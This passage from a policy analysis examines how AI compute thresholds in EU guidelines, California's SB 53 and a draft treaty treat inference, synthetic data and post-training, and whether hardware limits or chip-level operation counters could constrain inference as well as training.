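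The smaller model in the example would therefore count as using about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the threshold. If the rule counted only the compute used to adjust the model's parameters, the total would be 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission uses that narrower count for models below the systemic-risk category.

The guidelines also leave gaps. Developers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which the Commission says may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. Under that wording, the developer in the example could bring its count back down to 6 × 10^23 by publishing its training text. The guidelines also exempt the compute used to train the larger model that wrote the text, as well as compute for evaluations and exploratory research.

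Inference in deployment does not count toward the EU threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider it outside the purpose of a threshold aimed at developers, because the people who use it are further downstream. They would count inference that is part of training, but they warn that the boundary between training and deployment is "rapidly dissolving". Ansari writes that the EU threshold does not address inference, which is correct only for deployment.

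California's law on frontier AI sets a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, since the model has to produce answers before they can be rewarded. The definition mentions neither synthetic data nor inference in deployment. A state agency must recommend by January 2027 whether to update it.

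Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting unusually heavy inference towards the threshold. Simply adding deployment compute to training compute would work badly, because a model's total would depend on how many customers it had. A legal model could become illegal by gaining users, and its developer could not know the total before release.

Ord considers a lower threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26, for models trained to use a lot of inference, but he concedes that this would blur a clear rule. He also notes that the EU can classify a model by its capabilities, and that its code of practice requires developers to account for inference when they assess risks. These options suit a regulator that examines individual models, but they would be harder to use in a treaty because rival governments would have to agree on what each model could do.

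### Would a cap cause the shift?

Developers began to rely less on large training runs even though no cap required it. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that if pretraining compute had kept growing as it did in earlier generations, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining.

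Epoch AI attributes the change to better returns from post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models were better at coding, and OpenAI lacked the time and data to apply the new methods to a larger model.

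GPT-5 is stronger evidence of a shift towards post-training than of a shift towards inference in deployment. The two are connected, because a model trained to reason at length uses more tokens when it runs, but Epoch AI did not measure how much of the improvement came from longer answers. It also thought the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, and it expected training runs to grow again with GPT-6.

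Judged by timing, heavier use of inference under a future cap would look like an existing trend continuing, unless it grew faster than before. It would be better evidence that the cap had redirected competition if developers trained models to just below the limit and used unusually heavy inference on each task.

A binding cap on training compute would also free some chips for inference, and a company can make that switch much more easily than a shipyard can change what it builds. The cap might free few chips, though, because final training runs use only a small share of a developer's research compute. It would probably increase inference more by changing incentives, since inference would become one of the few legal ways to get better results and the smaller permitted models would be cheaper to run.

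A cap on training compute would probably still lower total capability, because without it developers could train larger models and use heavy inference on those too. Ord expects the most capable systems to remain those that use large amounts of compute. Developers' ability to make up for less training with more inference is most serious for a government that wants to prevent a particular capability, especially one that involves a few tasks with easily checked answers.

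### Reaching inference through hardware

Inference also needs chips, so a limit on hardware would restrict it. About 640 H100s, running at half their maximum speed for 8-bit numbers, would take a year to complete the 100 million tasks in the earlier example. The work would take more chips in practice, because chips often have to wait for data from memory during inference. A country with a fixed stock of chips would have to choose between producing longer answers and producing more answers.

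A limit on inference compute would have to cover the total number of chips, including those in small clusters. Otherwise, inference work could be divided among forty clusters of sixteen H100s, each small enough to escape the monitoring in the 2025 draft treaty. The limit would also have to cover memory, which helped make the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, good at inference even though it was slow at training.

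Chips that count their own operations could count both training and inference, so nobody would need to tell the two apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for small security circuits that reduce a chip's allowance with every authorized computation. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype. The H100 already has operation counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them.

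The alternative is to regulate inference where it takes place. Ansari examined twenty ways to do this, such as monitoring requests and verifying which model answers them, and found that companies already use the basic technology for fifteen. But none is adequate against a government with strong technical capabilities that runs the models itself, which is the case a treaty would have to address. Domestic regulation is easier, at least when the companies running the models cooperate.

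A hardware limit tight enough to restrict inference would also restrict the ordinary use of existing models in hospitals, laboratories and offices. The 2025 draft treaty deliberately does not restrict that use. Limiting inference as well as training would mean asking governments to give up much more than the next generation of models.
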